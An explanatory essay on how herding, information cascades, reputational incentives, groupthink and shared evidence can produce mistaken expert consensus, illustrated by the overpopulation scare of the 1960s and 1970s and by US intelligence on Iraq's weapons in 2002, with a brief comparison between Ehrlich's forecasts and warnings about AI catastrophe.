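# Expert consensuses later judged to have been products of herding

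## What herding is and how a consensus comes to be blamed on it

Herding is agreement that arises because people follow one another. Experts may do this because they take a colleague's opinion as a sign that the colleague knows something, because agreeing is safer for their reputations than standing out, or because they dislike being the odd one out. In each case, the agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. A consensus is agreement among most recognised experts on a claim, as shown by surveys, official reports or the technical literature. The view of one famous author does not qualify, even if it is widely read.

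Critics have blamed herding for several expert consensuses that turned out wrong or partly wrong. The best-known cases concern famine from overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, Iraq's weapons in 2002, dietary fat, macroeconomics before the 2008 financial crisis, and neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, which most AI researchers once dismissed. In each case, critics are claiming that most experts held the view, that the view was wrong, and that they held it because others did.

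*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines an investor as herding if learning what others have done reverses the decision she would otherwise have made. Herding is hard to show because nobody can observe that original decision. A profession can reach agreement in four ways, only three of which involve following anyone.

### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when people reasonably copy those before them and ignore their own evidence, so that later endorsements add no new information. Two papers developed the idea independently in 1992. One of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners arrive one at a time. Each starts with a very slight lean towards A (51 to 49) and has received a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour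 B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner sees this and reckons that the first diner's tip and her own cancel out, so she follows her slight lean and also picks A. The third diner therefore learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model herding in a way that yields exact numbers. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide in turn whether to accept it. Each person has one private piece of evidence, a "signal", which points the right way with probability p, where p is above one half. The signals err independently. Everyone sees what earlier people decided but not their signals. A person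 who finds the evidence evenly balanced, counting both their own signal and the earlier decisions, tosses a coin.

Suppose the claim is true and p is 0.6. Ann decides first and follows her signal. Bob can read her signal off her choice. If his own agrees, he does as she did; if it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. Three things can then have happened:

- Both accept, with probability p(1+p)/2, which is 0.48. Either both signals were favourable, or Ann's was and Bob's coin fell her way.
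- Both reject, with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, which is 0.28.
- They split, with probability p(1−p), which is 0.24.

Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob both accepted, she knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. A contrary signal of her own cancels Ann's and still leaves Bob's choice tipping the balance, so she accepts whatever her evidence is. The fourth person learns nothing from her and stands exactly where she stood, and so does everyone after. If both rejected, the same reasoning locks in rejection. If they split, their signals cancel and Carol starts afresh as Ann did. Splits cannot go on for long: after ten people the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore the chance that the first pair both err, divided by the chance that they do not split:

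(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching everyone else in the profession decide lowers the chance of error by only about three percentage points.

Groups do far better when their members judge independently. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows that a majority vote grows more accurate as the group grows, if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. If 101 such people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

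| Chance that each person's evidence is right | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong cascade | Wrong majority among 101 independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19% | under 0.1% |

The same arithmetic shows how badly an outsider can misread a count of endorsements. Ten independent endorsements at p = 0.6 would put the odds that a claim is true at about 58 to 1, but in a cascade the odds stay at 12 to 7 however many more people endorse it.

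The model applies only when people see one another's verdicts but not the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), notes that a group settles on the truth when everybody's signals are public. It also notes that cascades depend on coarse choices such as accept or reject. When people can give finely graded answers, each answer usually reveals some of its author's evidence, so the group keeps learning. Researchers who publish their data and argue over it in print are therefore unlikely to form a cascade. One is much more likely among specialists in neighbouring fields who accept the verdict without reading the papers. The 1992 paper makes this point about physics, where few people can examine the evidence for every major theory, and Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a theory's fate to depend partly on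 the reputation of its first advocates. If the first person to speak is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everybody follows at once and the whole consensus rests on one signal. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which would have kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

Laboratory tests give the theory mixed support. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people to guess in turn which of two urns a draw had come from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found in a further experiment that the simple rule "follow your own signal" fitted behaviour better than the careful inference the model assumes. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting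 Information Cascades*, used longer queues of 20 or 40 people. Cascades began in all 322 of their runs but lasted to the end in only 25. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade held evidence against the crowd's choice, and cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. At least in simple games played for small sums, people give their own evidence more weight than the model's rational agents do, and this helps the group.

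### What breaks a cascade, and what keeps an error going

Even in the pure model, a cascade is fragile. In Carol's case, with p = 0.6, the two acceptances before hers put the odds that the claim is true at 12 to 7. Her own contrary signal cuts the odds by a third, to 8 to 7, so she still accepts. If someone then publishes a single contrary finding, no stronger than the evidence each person already holds, everyone after that starts from 8 to 7. A person whose private evidence also points against the claim ends up below even odds and rejects it, so choices carry information again. This happens even if thousands of people have joined the cascade in the meantime, because their choices added no information.

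A steady supply of public findings tends to correct a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the chance that the thousandth person in line finds the correct cascade under way when p is 0.75. The chance is 81% with no public findings, 86% with one on average, and 98% with ten.

A cascade alone therefore does not easily explain an error that lasts for decades while contrary evidence keeps appearing. In some cases, little public evidence may have appeared. The 1992 paper's example is tonsillectomy. For decades surgeons removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, with no controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and only local medical opinion could account for the difference. We would expect such variation if doctors in each district had copied the first movers there, though fees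 and parents' expectations could also have kept the operation going.

The other possibility is that people agree for reasons besides inference. They may be punished for dissenting, benefit in practice from doing what others do, or prefer to conform. Agreement produced in these ways, unlike a cascade, grows harder to shift the longer it lasts. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor simulated scientists who choose between two treatments, one slightly better, and share their results openly with their neighbours. Each scientist also gains a little for every neighbour who makes the same choice and loses a little for every neighbour who does not. Under these conditions the community can settle on a false belief and stay there despite the shared data. Weatherall and O'Connor illustrate this with Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had student doctors in Vienna wash their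 hands before attending births. About 10% of patients in his clinic had been dying of childbed fever, against 3 to 4% in the midwives' clinic next door. Deaths fell sharply, but his peers rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor concede that nobody can know that conformity was the reason. His peers also found his theory of "cadaverous particles" too remote from their own ideas of disease.

### Reputational herding

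People in a cascade believe what they say. In reputational herding, by contrast, experts may privately think the majority is mistaken but follow it because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this can be rational for investment managers who worry about their standing in the labour market.

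They assume that some managers are able and others are not, and that neither the managers nor their employers know which. Able managers receive signals that partly reveal the same truth, so those signals tend to match, while the others receive only noise. Two managers who make the same choice therefore look more able than two who disagree, even if the choice was a mistake, because bad luck can mislead two able managers at once.

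*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simplified model of the incentive to copy, in which two able managers always receive the same signal. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and that a poor manager's is right half the time. The first manager has declined an investment, but the second has a signal in favour, so the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. Suppose also that the employer assumes both managers act on their own evidence. If the second manager invests, the employer puts the chance that he is able at 53% if he is right and 13% if he is wrong. If he copies the first manager, the figures are 65% if both are right and 46% if both are wrong. Copying is therefore much better for his reputation, and being wrong along with the first manager leaves it only slightly worse than being right alone.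 An employer who understands this incentive will learn nothing from the second manager's choice, and neither will anyone else.

Scharfstein and Stein held that the effect requires able people's signals to be correlated. *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), shows that the effect generally arises in the original model without that correlation. The theory therefore applies more widely, since a critic need not show that the best experts in a field see the same things. But the critic still needs evidence about motives, such as private letters, anonymous surveys or later confessions that contradict what people said in public, because a career incentive alone shows only that they would have benefited from herding.

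### Groupthink

"Groupthink" is the term people use most often, but it has the narrowest proper meaning. Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, gave the word that meaning in 1971 after wondering how John F. Kennedy's advisers could have accepted the plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. He meant the tendency of a close-knit small group to suppress doubt in order to keep its unity. According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), the theory treats cohesion as necessary but not sufficient. The group must also be under stress and have structural faults, such as isolation from outsiders or a leader who shows his preference early. These conditions lead to eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, the rationalising away of warnings, belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and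 "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. Janis insisted that practically all the symptoms must be present, along with the conditions that lead to them and the defects in decision-making that result.

Few charges of groupthink meet that standard. A profession of several thousand people in rival universities is not a small, close-knit group, although a committee that writes its official report may be one. *A brief history of groupthink*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, records that a US presidential commission found "'groupthink' on an international scale" when it reported in 2005 on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The commission was using the word loosely, to mean any excessive agreement.

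The strict theory also has weak support. Aldag, who has criticized it for decades, cites an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions. Two held up, and seven results were significantly in the opposite direction. Other studies found that cohesion made people more willing to dissent. Individual symptoms may still matter, and pressure on dissenters plainly can, but finding one symptom does not establish the syndrome.

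### Common evidence

Experts can also agree because they all saw the same facts, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious" herding. For example, every fund manager might sell shares because interest rates jumped, without imitating anyone. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to distinguish this from real imitation using market data.

Shared evidence can mislead everyone at once. Suppose all 101 voters in the jury example rely on a single report that is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 60% of the time, and the other hundred votes add no accuracy. The majority's accuracy depends on the number of independent sources, meaning pieces of evidence whose errors are unrelated.

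A shared assumption can do the same damage even when the data are separate. If a hundred surveyors measure a hundred fields with tapes from one faulty batch, they will all be wrong in the same direction, even though none of them copied another's measurements. Whether to call that herding depends on why they chose the tapes. If each had good reason to trust the maker, they made an honest common mistake. If they bought that make because every respectable surveyor did, they copied the choice of method, and a critic has to look for the herding there.

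### Seven warning signs

People who blame a consensus on herding often have a stake in that judgment. Dissenters who turned out to be right, rival schools and officials explaining a failure all have reasons to favor it. Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the Covid-19 pandemic, used the word "groupthink" fifteen times in his evidence to Parliament about the government's response. Two social psychologists, Stephen Reicher and John Drury, replied that the word was obscuring the real reasons for the bad decisions. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, told Yale Alumni Magazine that a bad decision may come from bad intelligence or bad assumptions rather than groupthink.

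So it helps to decide in advance what to look for. The working list below combines faults that official inquiries have reported with conditions from the theory of herding. No inquiry or paper sets it out in this form.

1. Few independent sources: many endorsements trace back to a handful of studies, informants or data sets.
2. Confidence without new evidence: experts grow surer of the claim while little fresh evidence comes in.
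3. Contrary evidence explained away: each awkward finding gets its own excuse, and belief in the claim never weakens.
4. Dissent penalised: people who question the claim lose funding, posts or a hearing.
5. A shared model: experts who seem to work separately depend on the same assumption, method or theory.
6. Misses not counted: predictions fail and nobody keeps score.
7. Endorsement rewarded: backing the claim brings money, standing or influence whatever the evidence.

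In the cases that follow, a sign of herding counts only if it was on record before the verdict, because once a consensus has collapsed, almost any meeting looks closed-minded and any snub to a dissenter looks like persecution. Aldag describes how the loosest users of "groupthink" apply the term to whatever preceded a bad outcome, so every failure confirms it. Even a sign recorded early proves little if it was just as common where the experts were right, so the same checks are also needed for consensuses that were accused of herding and held up.

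## First check that the experts agreed and were wrong: overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s

The overpopulation scare shows why a critic should check that the experts agreed, and that they were wrong, before looking for herding. The name covers three different claims:

1. The world's population would keep growing fast.
2. Rapid growth would hold back the economic development of poor countries.
3. Famine would kill hundreds of millions of people within a decade or two, whatever anyone did.

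Different people held these claims, and the claims fared very differently.

### Who held each claim

Specialists agreed on the first point. In 1963 a US National Academy of Sciences panel wrote in *World Population Problems* that the world's population was just over three billion and growing by about 2% a year. At that rate it would double every 35 years, and the panel thought the rate was still rising.

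The second claim guided the US aid agency, the World Bank and the large American foundations. Its main support was a 1958 simulation of India's economy by the demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover. Children consume without producing, so Coale and Hoover expected a high birth rate to leave less money for investment. On their assumptions, halving the birth rate would make income per person 40% higher within 30 years. In 1971 the National Academy of Sciences also concluded that rapid population growth did serious economic harm. Yet according to the National Academies' 1986 review, *Population Growth and Economic Development*, the Academy had conceded in its 1971 report that countries' population growth showed no statistical association with their growth in income per person.

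Several economists disputed the second claim at the time. Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to adopt more productive methods. Simon Kuznets, who won the Nobel prize in 1971, compared countries and found no clear sign that population growth slowed income growth. Colin Clark thought the Earth could feed many times its existing population. Julian Simon, later the best-known dissenter, joined them in the 1970s. At the UN population conference of 1974, nonaligned, communist and Catholic countries rejected the American proposals for slowing population growth.

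The third claim came mainly from a few popular authors. William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, put the date in the title of their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!*. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialized in butterflies, reached far more readers. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs". The first edition, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), set these famines in the 1970s. The 1971 revision extended the period to the end of the 1980s and forecast at least ten million deaths in each year of the 1970s. The book opens with a frightening taxi ride through the crowds of Delhi. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Delhi had about 2.8 million people at the time,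 compared with roughly 8 million in Paris.

Most demographers did not side with Ehrlich. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, examined letters and memoranda from the time. Coale, then president of the American demographers' association, complained in 1968 that it had become fashionable to blame population growth for almost every national failing. In 1970 an internal memorandum at the Population Council, a leading funder of American demography, called Ehrlich's campaign group "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Ehrlich wrote that the Council's leaders hated his guts. This criticism mostly concerned pollution, social unrest and compulsory limits on childbearing, so it is good evidence that demographers rejected Ehrlich's outlook, but weaker evidence that they could forecast harvests better than he could.

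Few outsiders heard any of this, because demographers seldom criticised Ehrlich in public. They held back because public alarm about population growth won support for their own programmes, according to Merchant and Grace (2024) in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*. Readers could easily take their silence for agreement.

Official reports were also much milder than the bestsellers. In *Population and The American Future* (1972), the Commission on Population Growth and the American Future found no convincing economic argument for further US population growth and recommended gradual, voluntary stabilisation. No survey or official report shows that most experts expected famine on Ehrlich's scale. A charge of expert herding therefore has to be about the second claim, on which demographers and aid officials did agree.

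### What happened

| Measure | 1960s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| World population growth per year | 2.3% in 1963 | 0.9% in 2023 |
| Children per woman, worldwide | over 5 | 2.3 |
| Food energy per person | 1961 level | 24% higher by 2000 |
| Famine deaths per decade | over 10 million | about 1 to 2 million |

The first claim was right for a while. The world now has about eight billion people, but Our World in Data's *Population Growth* dates the peak growth rate to 1963, the same year the Academy panel thought it was still rising. In developing countries outside China, growth had barely slowed by the early 1980s, from 2.5% to 2.4% a year, so a 1968 prediction of another fifteen years of rapid growth there was correct.

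The famine forecast failed. Ehrlich's minimum implied 100 million deaths in the 1970s, more than three times the toll of China's famine of 1959–61, the worst on record. Famines still occur, but their death toll has fallen far, according to Our World in Data figures reported in bne IntelliNews' *Famines kill far fewer people than they used to* (2025). Bangladesh had a famine in 1973–74, which the 1986 National Academies panel attributed mainly to labourers losing the means to buy food, and to hoarding by speculators.

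On the second claim, that panel still concluded that slower population growth would help most developing countries, but by much less than its predecessors had thought. The 1971 report considered a fall in the birth rate from 40 to 30 per thousand, which slows population growth by one percentage point a year, and in effect added the whole point to the growth of income per person. Over 30 years, that makes people about 35% richer. But fewer births eventually mean fewer workers, and the 1986 panel used a typical estimate that a 1% smaller workforce cuts output by half a percent. That leaves a gain of only half a point a year, which makes people 16% richer after 30 years.

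The panel also found little evidence that population growth reduces saving, the link Coale and Hoover had relied on. It put more weight on markets, property rights and government policy. After China reformed its farming in 1979, for example, rural incomes rose 15% a year, far more than slower population growth could explain.

So the old consensus had exaggerated a real effect. Kelley (1999), in *The Population Debate in Historical Perspective*, adds that economists who studied population had not changed their minds much by 1986, but their opinions had gained influence relative to those of demographers and biologists. Whether "the experts" were wrong therefore depends partly on which profession one counts.

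### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Many people treat Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon as proof that Ehrlich was wrong. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with a notional $200 on each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

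Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) reran the bet over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the 1980s were among his fifteen worst periods. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) scored each metal separately for each calendar decade and found a roughly even split between the two men.

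Neither result is strong evidence for Ehrlich. The 98 periods overlap (1900–1910 and 1901–1911 share nine years), so they amount to only about ten independent decades, and six wins in ten could easily be chance. The longer record favours Simon. Ritchie found that the five prices have shown little overall trend since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

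Metal prices are a poor test of a forecast about food. Simon later offered to bet on measures of human welfare such as calorie intake and life expectancy, and *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, reports that he would have won clearly.

### Did the warnings prevent the famine?

A prediction can turn out wrong because people heeded the warning. Some of Ehrlich's defenders credit the alarm with the spread of family planning and with the Green Revolution, in which farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted high-yielding wheat and rice.

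*The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, too late to deserve most of the credit. Norman Borlaug began breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed in bulk by 1966. India had started its family planning programme in 1952, and the US aid agency opened its population office in 1965. Earlier, quieter warnings have a better claim to credit, since fear of hunger was one reason foundations and governments paid for this work. The 1986 panel noted that births fell sharply in Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand in the 1970s as governments expanded family planning. The timing doesn't prove that family planning caused the decline, and rising incomes and schooling may explain part of it.

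The defence does not apply to Ehrlich's own forecast. He allowed that emergency programmes could save many lives, but he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would die in spite of them, so the success of such programmes does not vindicate his forecast.

Other defenders make a weaker claim. According to RealClearMarkets (2026), the New York Times called Ehrlich's predictions "premature" in its obituary after he died in March 2026. Paul Murtaugh, quoted on the blog The NESS (2018), called it "irrefutable" that populations cannot expand forever on a finite Earth. The blog responds that nobody disputes this, and that the parts Ehrlich added were wrong. A prediction without a date cannot be proved wrong, so it does not rescue his failed prediction, which had one.

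The alarm also did harm. During India's state of emergency in 1975–77, officials sterilised millions of people, many under threat or pressure. China later imposed its one-child limit. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a recent tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a "visionary", and recalls that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for compulsory sterilisation in India. Most demographers opposed compulsion, but Merchant notes that supposedly voluntary programmes also imposed contraception on people who did not want it. The 1986 panel supported family planning but found it hard to justify drastic legal or financial penalties for having children. That judgment would have been just as sound in 1970, even for someone who fully accepted the second claim.

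### The comparison with AI catastrophe

Sceptics of the idea that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe often bring up Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) sets his line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" beside an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had written that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists the population bomb among catastrophes that never came, and dismisses the AI warnings too.

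There are real likenesses. Both groups expect fast growth to continue, and both say that little time is left. The population debate supplies an extreme example of the first habit. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls a forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve to past population figures:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

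The formula fit past population figures well, but it predicts an infinite population in November 2026. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, when the true number was under eight billion. Parents had begun to choose smaller families, and no one could have predicted that from the old figures. Some forecasts of runaway AI progress use the same type of curve, in which growth feeds on itself, and are open to the same objection.

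The differences between Ehrlich's and Yudkowsky's warnings matter more than the similarities. World population growth had peaked five years before Ehrlich's book appeared, whereas AI systems have kept improving since Yudkowsky wrote. Ehrlich said famine would come regardless, while Yudkowsky's warning applies only if somebody builds a particular kind of machine. Our survival so far therefore doesn't prove him wrong, but the condition also makes his warning hard to judge. Warnings about AI also have more support within the relevant field. Demographers mostly kept their distance from Ehrlich, but in surveys many AI researchers give extinction a real probability.

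The main disagreement is about whether people could correct problems as they arise. When food or metal runs short, its price rises, and people use less, produce more and find substitutes. The 1986 panel used this process to explain why shortages had done less damage than people feared. A similar process could work for AI if it causes harm gradually and visibly, but not if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. The overpopulation case doesn't show which is more likely.

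A list of failed prophecies also settles little, because the compiler chooses the entries and may misjudge them. For example, a 2019 warning said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and the CSIS commentary counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people. But that is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, which makes the warning look reasonable. The NESS says Ehrlich's past errors are a reason to be sceptical of his later predictions but don't prove them wrong. Those errors are even weaker evidence against different people making a different claim.

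### Warning signs on record before 1980

Six of the seven warning signs were present, though not all for the same claim. On famine, a chain of popular books gave the impression of many independent voices. Ehrlich borrowed his title and several themes from a pamphlet by the businessman Hugh Moore. Moore had taken up the cause after reading a 1948 bestseller by the ornithologist William Vogt, whose population analysis came from material by the campaigner Guy Burch. In a 1945 book, Burch and a co-author put the most people the Earth could support at 2.5 billion. They had taken the number from experts who said in 1940 that the Earth could provide for everyone then alive, and had turned this reassurance into a limit. All these writers assumed that resources set a fixed ceiling on population.

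They also discounted facts that didn't fit their view. Burch kept citing biologists of this school even though the US population had grown more slowly in the 1930s than those biologists predicted, despite plentiful food. Ehrlich compared people who welcomed falling birth rates to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and announces spring.

The signs around the second claim are more troubling because the experts did agree on it. Merchant observes that Coale and Hoover's assumptions entirely determined their result, yet the Population Council and its allies presented it to governments as definitive proof. The Council and the Ford Foundation, which funded much of American demography, wanted to slow population growth abroad. A demographer who agreed with them was more likely to get a grant.

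The overpopulation case lacks one sign of herding, the punishment of dissent. Boserup, Clark and Kuznets published freely, and demographers who kept quiet about Ehrlich did so more to protect a benefit than to avoid a penalty.

Common evidence accounts for some of the agreement. Everyone could see the growth figures, and when India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, the United States shipped India about a fifth of the American wheat crop. An expert could have become alarmed about food without copying anybody. The case for herding is stronger on the economic claim. Merchant, a critic of population control, reports that the Academy's 1963 panel, which the Population Council paid for, repeated Coale and Hoover's findings without doing further research. The two reports therefore relied on the same simulation and were not separate evidence.

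## Count the independent sources: intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2002

The American intelligence agencies put their agreement about Iraq's weapons in writing, and investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion showed that the agencies were wrong. A critic still has to find out how many separate pieces of evidence the agreement rested on.

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agencies had never before written one devoted to Iraq's weapons. They finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months, and held a single long meeting to settle their differences.

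### What the agencies concluded and what investigators found

The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) give the agencies' main conclusions and how confident they were in each. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, later reported what had been there. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, compared the agencies' conclusions with the group's findings in its *Case Study* (2005).

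| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and was likely to have a weapon by 2007–2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to restart it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and most of its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq had destroyed its weapons and probably the rest of its agents by 1992, and had no mobile laboratories |
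| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, and had resumed production | High | Iraq had destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of production since |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that flew beyond the UN limit of 150 km | High | Correct |

The mistake was easier to make than the table suggests. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, gave up the weapons to get UN sanctions lifted, but wanted Iran and other rivals to think he might still have them. Only a handful of advisers knew the weapons were gone. His senior officers were surprised when he told them in late 2002, and many went on believing that he had chemical weapons in reserve. An analyst in Washington could reasonably have suspected the same. The agencies' high confidence is harder to explain, since they admitted in the same document to having "little specific information"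 about the chemical stockpile.

### One man and a hundred reports

The judgment about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball. He described mobile laboratories that made germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him but refused to let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected reports from human sources for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officials never tried to check his story. They saw themselves as a conduit and left it to analysts to judge his credibility.

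The analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, but a trained engineer could have invented such descriptions. The WMD Commission traces how the agencies' language grew firmer while the source stayed the same. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units.

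Three other people appeared to back Curveball up, with one report each. One of them had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the Defense HUMINT Service had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the service neither withdrew his report nor attached the warning to it, so analysts could tell it was suspect only if they remembered the warning and recognised the report as his. By July they were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, in which Powell, the secretary of state, made the case against Iraq. An official who knew of the warning attended the sessions where staff checked the speech, but did not realise that the information came from this man.

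Without the fabricator, the remaining sources were Curveball and two people who had each supplied one report. One of those two took back his story in October 2003. Investigators also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting in May.

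### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment rested mostly on physical evidence. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. Centrifuges enrich uranium for bombs by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Such tubes can serve as centrifuge rotors or as casings for small artillery rockets.

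Every agency accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. The Energy Department, which has the government's main body of nuclear expertise, thought they were badly suited to that use and more likely meant for rockets. Their dimensions and alloy matched those of the tubes in 81-millimetre rockets that Iraq had declared to UN inspectors in 1996.

The CIA preferred the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. It drew confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose specialists in conventional weapons said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later told investigators that they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early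 September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story and took it as more support for their theory. But Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was building centrifuges, so its answer was not evidence either way.

At the meeting on the estimate, four agencies favoured the centrifuge theory and two, the Energy and State Departments, disagreed. That count did not reflect the fact that the CIA's confidence came partly from Army specialists who had not looked up the rocket. A senior intelligence official complained to the commission that in such estimates the FBI's vote counts as much as the Energy Department's, whatever the subject.

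### From tanker trucks to a stockpile

For chemical weapons, the main evidence was satellite pictures of a distinctive tanker truck, the Samarra type, at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had regularly used these trucks in chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts reasoned in three steps:

1. The trucks showed that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
2. There were so many movements that Iraq must already have issued the weapons to its forces.
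3. To have issued them, it must have resumed production within the past year.

Each step might be right, but each adds a chance of error. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being right when the one before it is right, the whole chain has only a 51% chance of being right. The WMD Commission uses the term "layering" for the fault of building a new judgment on an old one without carrying over the old one's uncertainty. The trucks might have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire. After the war, imagery specialists looked again at one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

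The activity also seemed to increase in the spring of 2002, but at least some of the apparent increase may have come from the United States taking more pictures. It more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites over 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it began photographing depots it had rarely looked at before. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed.

Layering also linked judgements about different kinds of weapon. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. The agencies' high confidence about both chemical and biological weapons therefore came partly from Curveball.

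### When repetition looks like confirmation

Senior officials read much of this material in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles delivered each morning. Several articles on one subject looked like mounting confirmation even when they all relied on a single source. When an official asked a question, the answer often came as another article on the subject. CIA reports usually did not show whether two of them came from the same informant. People in experiments on double-counting make much the same mistake of treating repeated information as independent confirmation.

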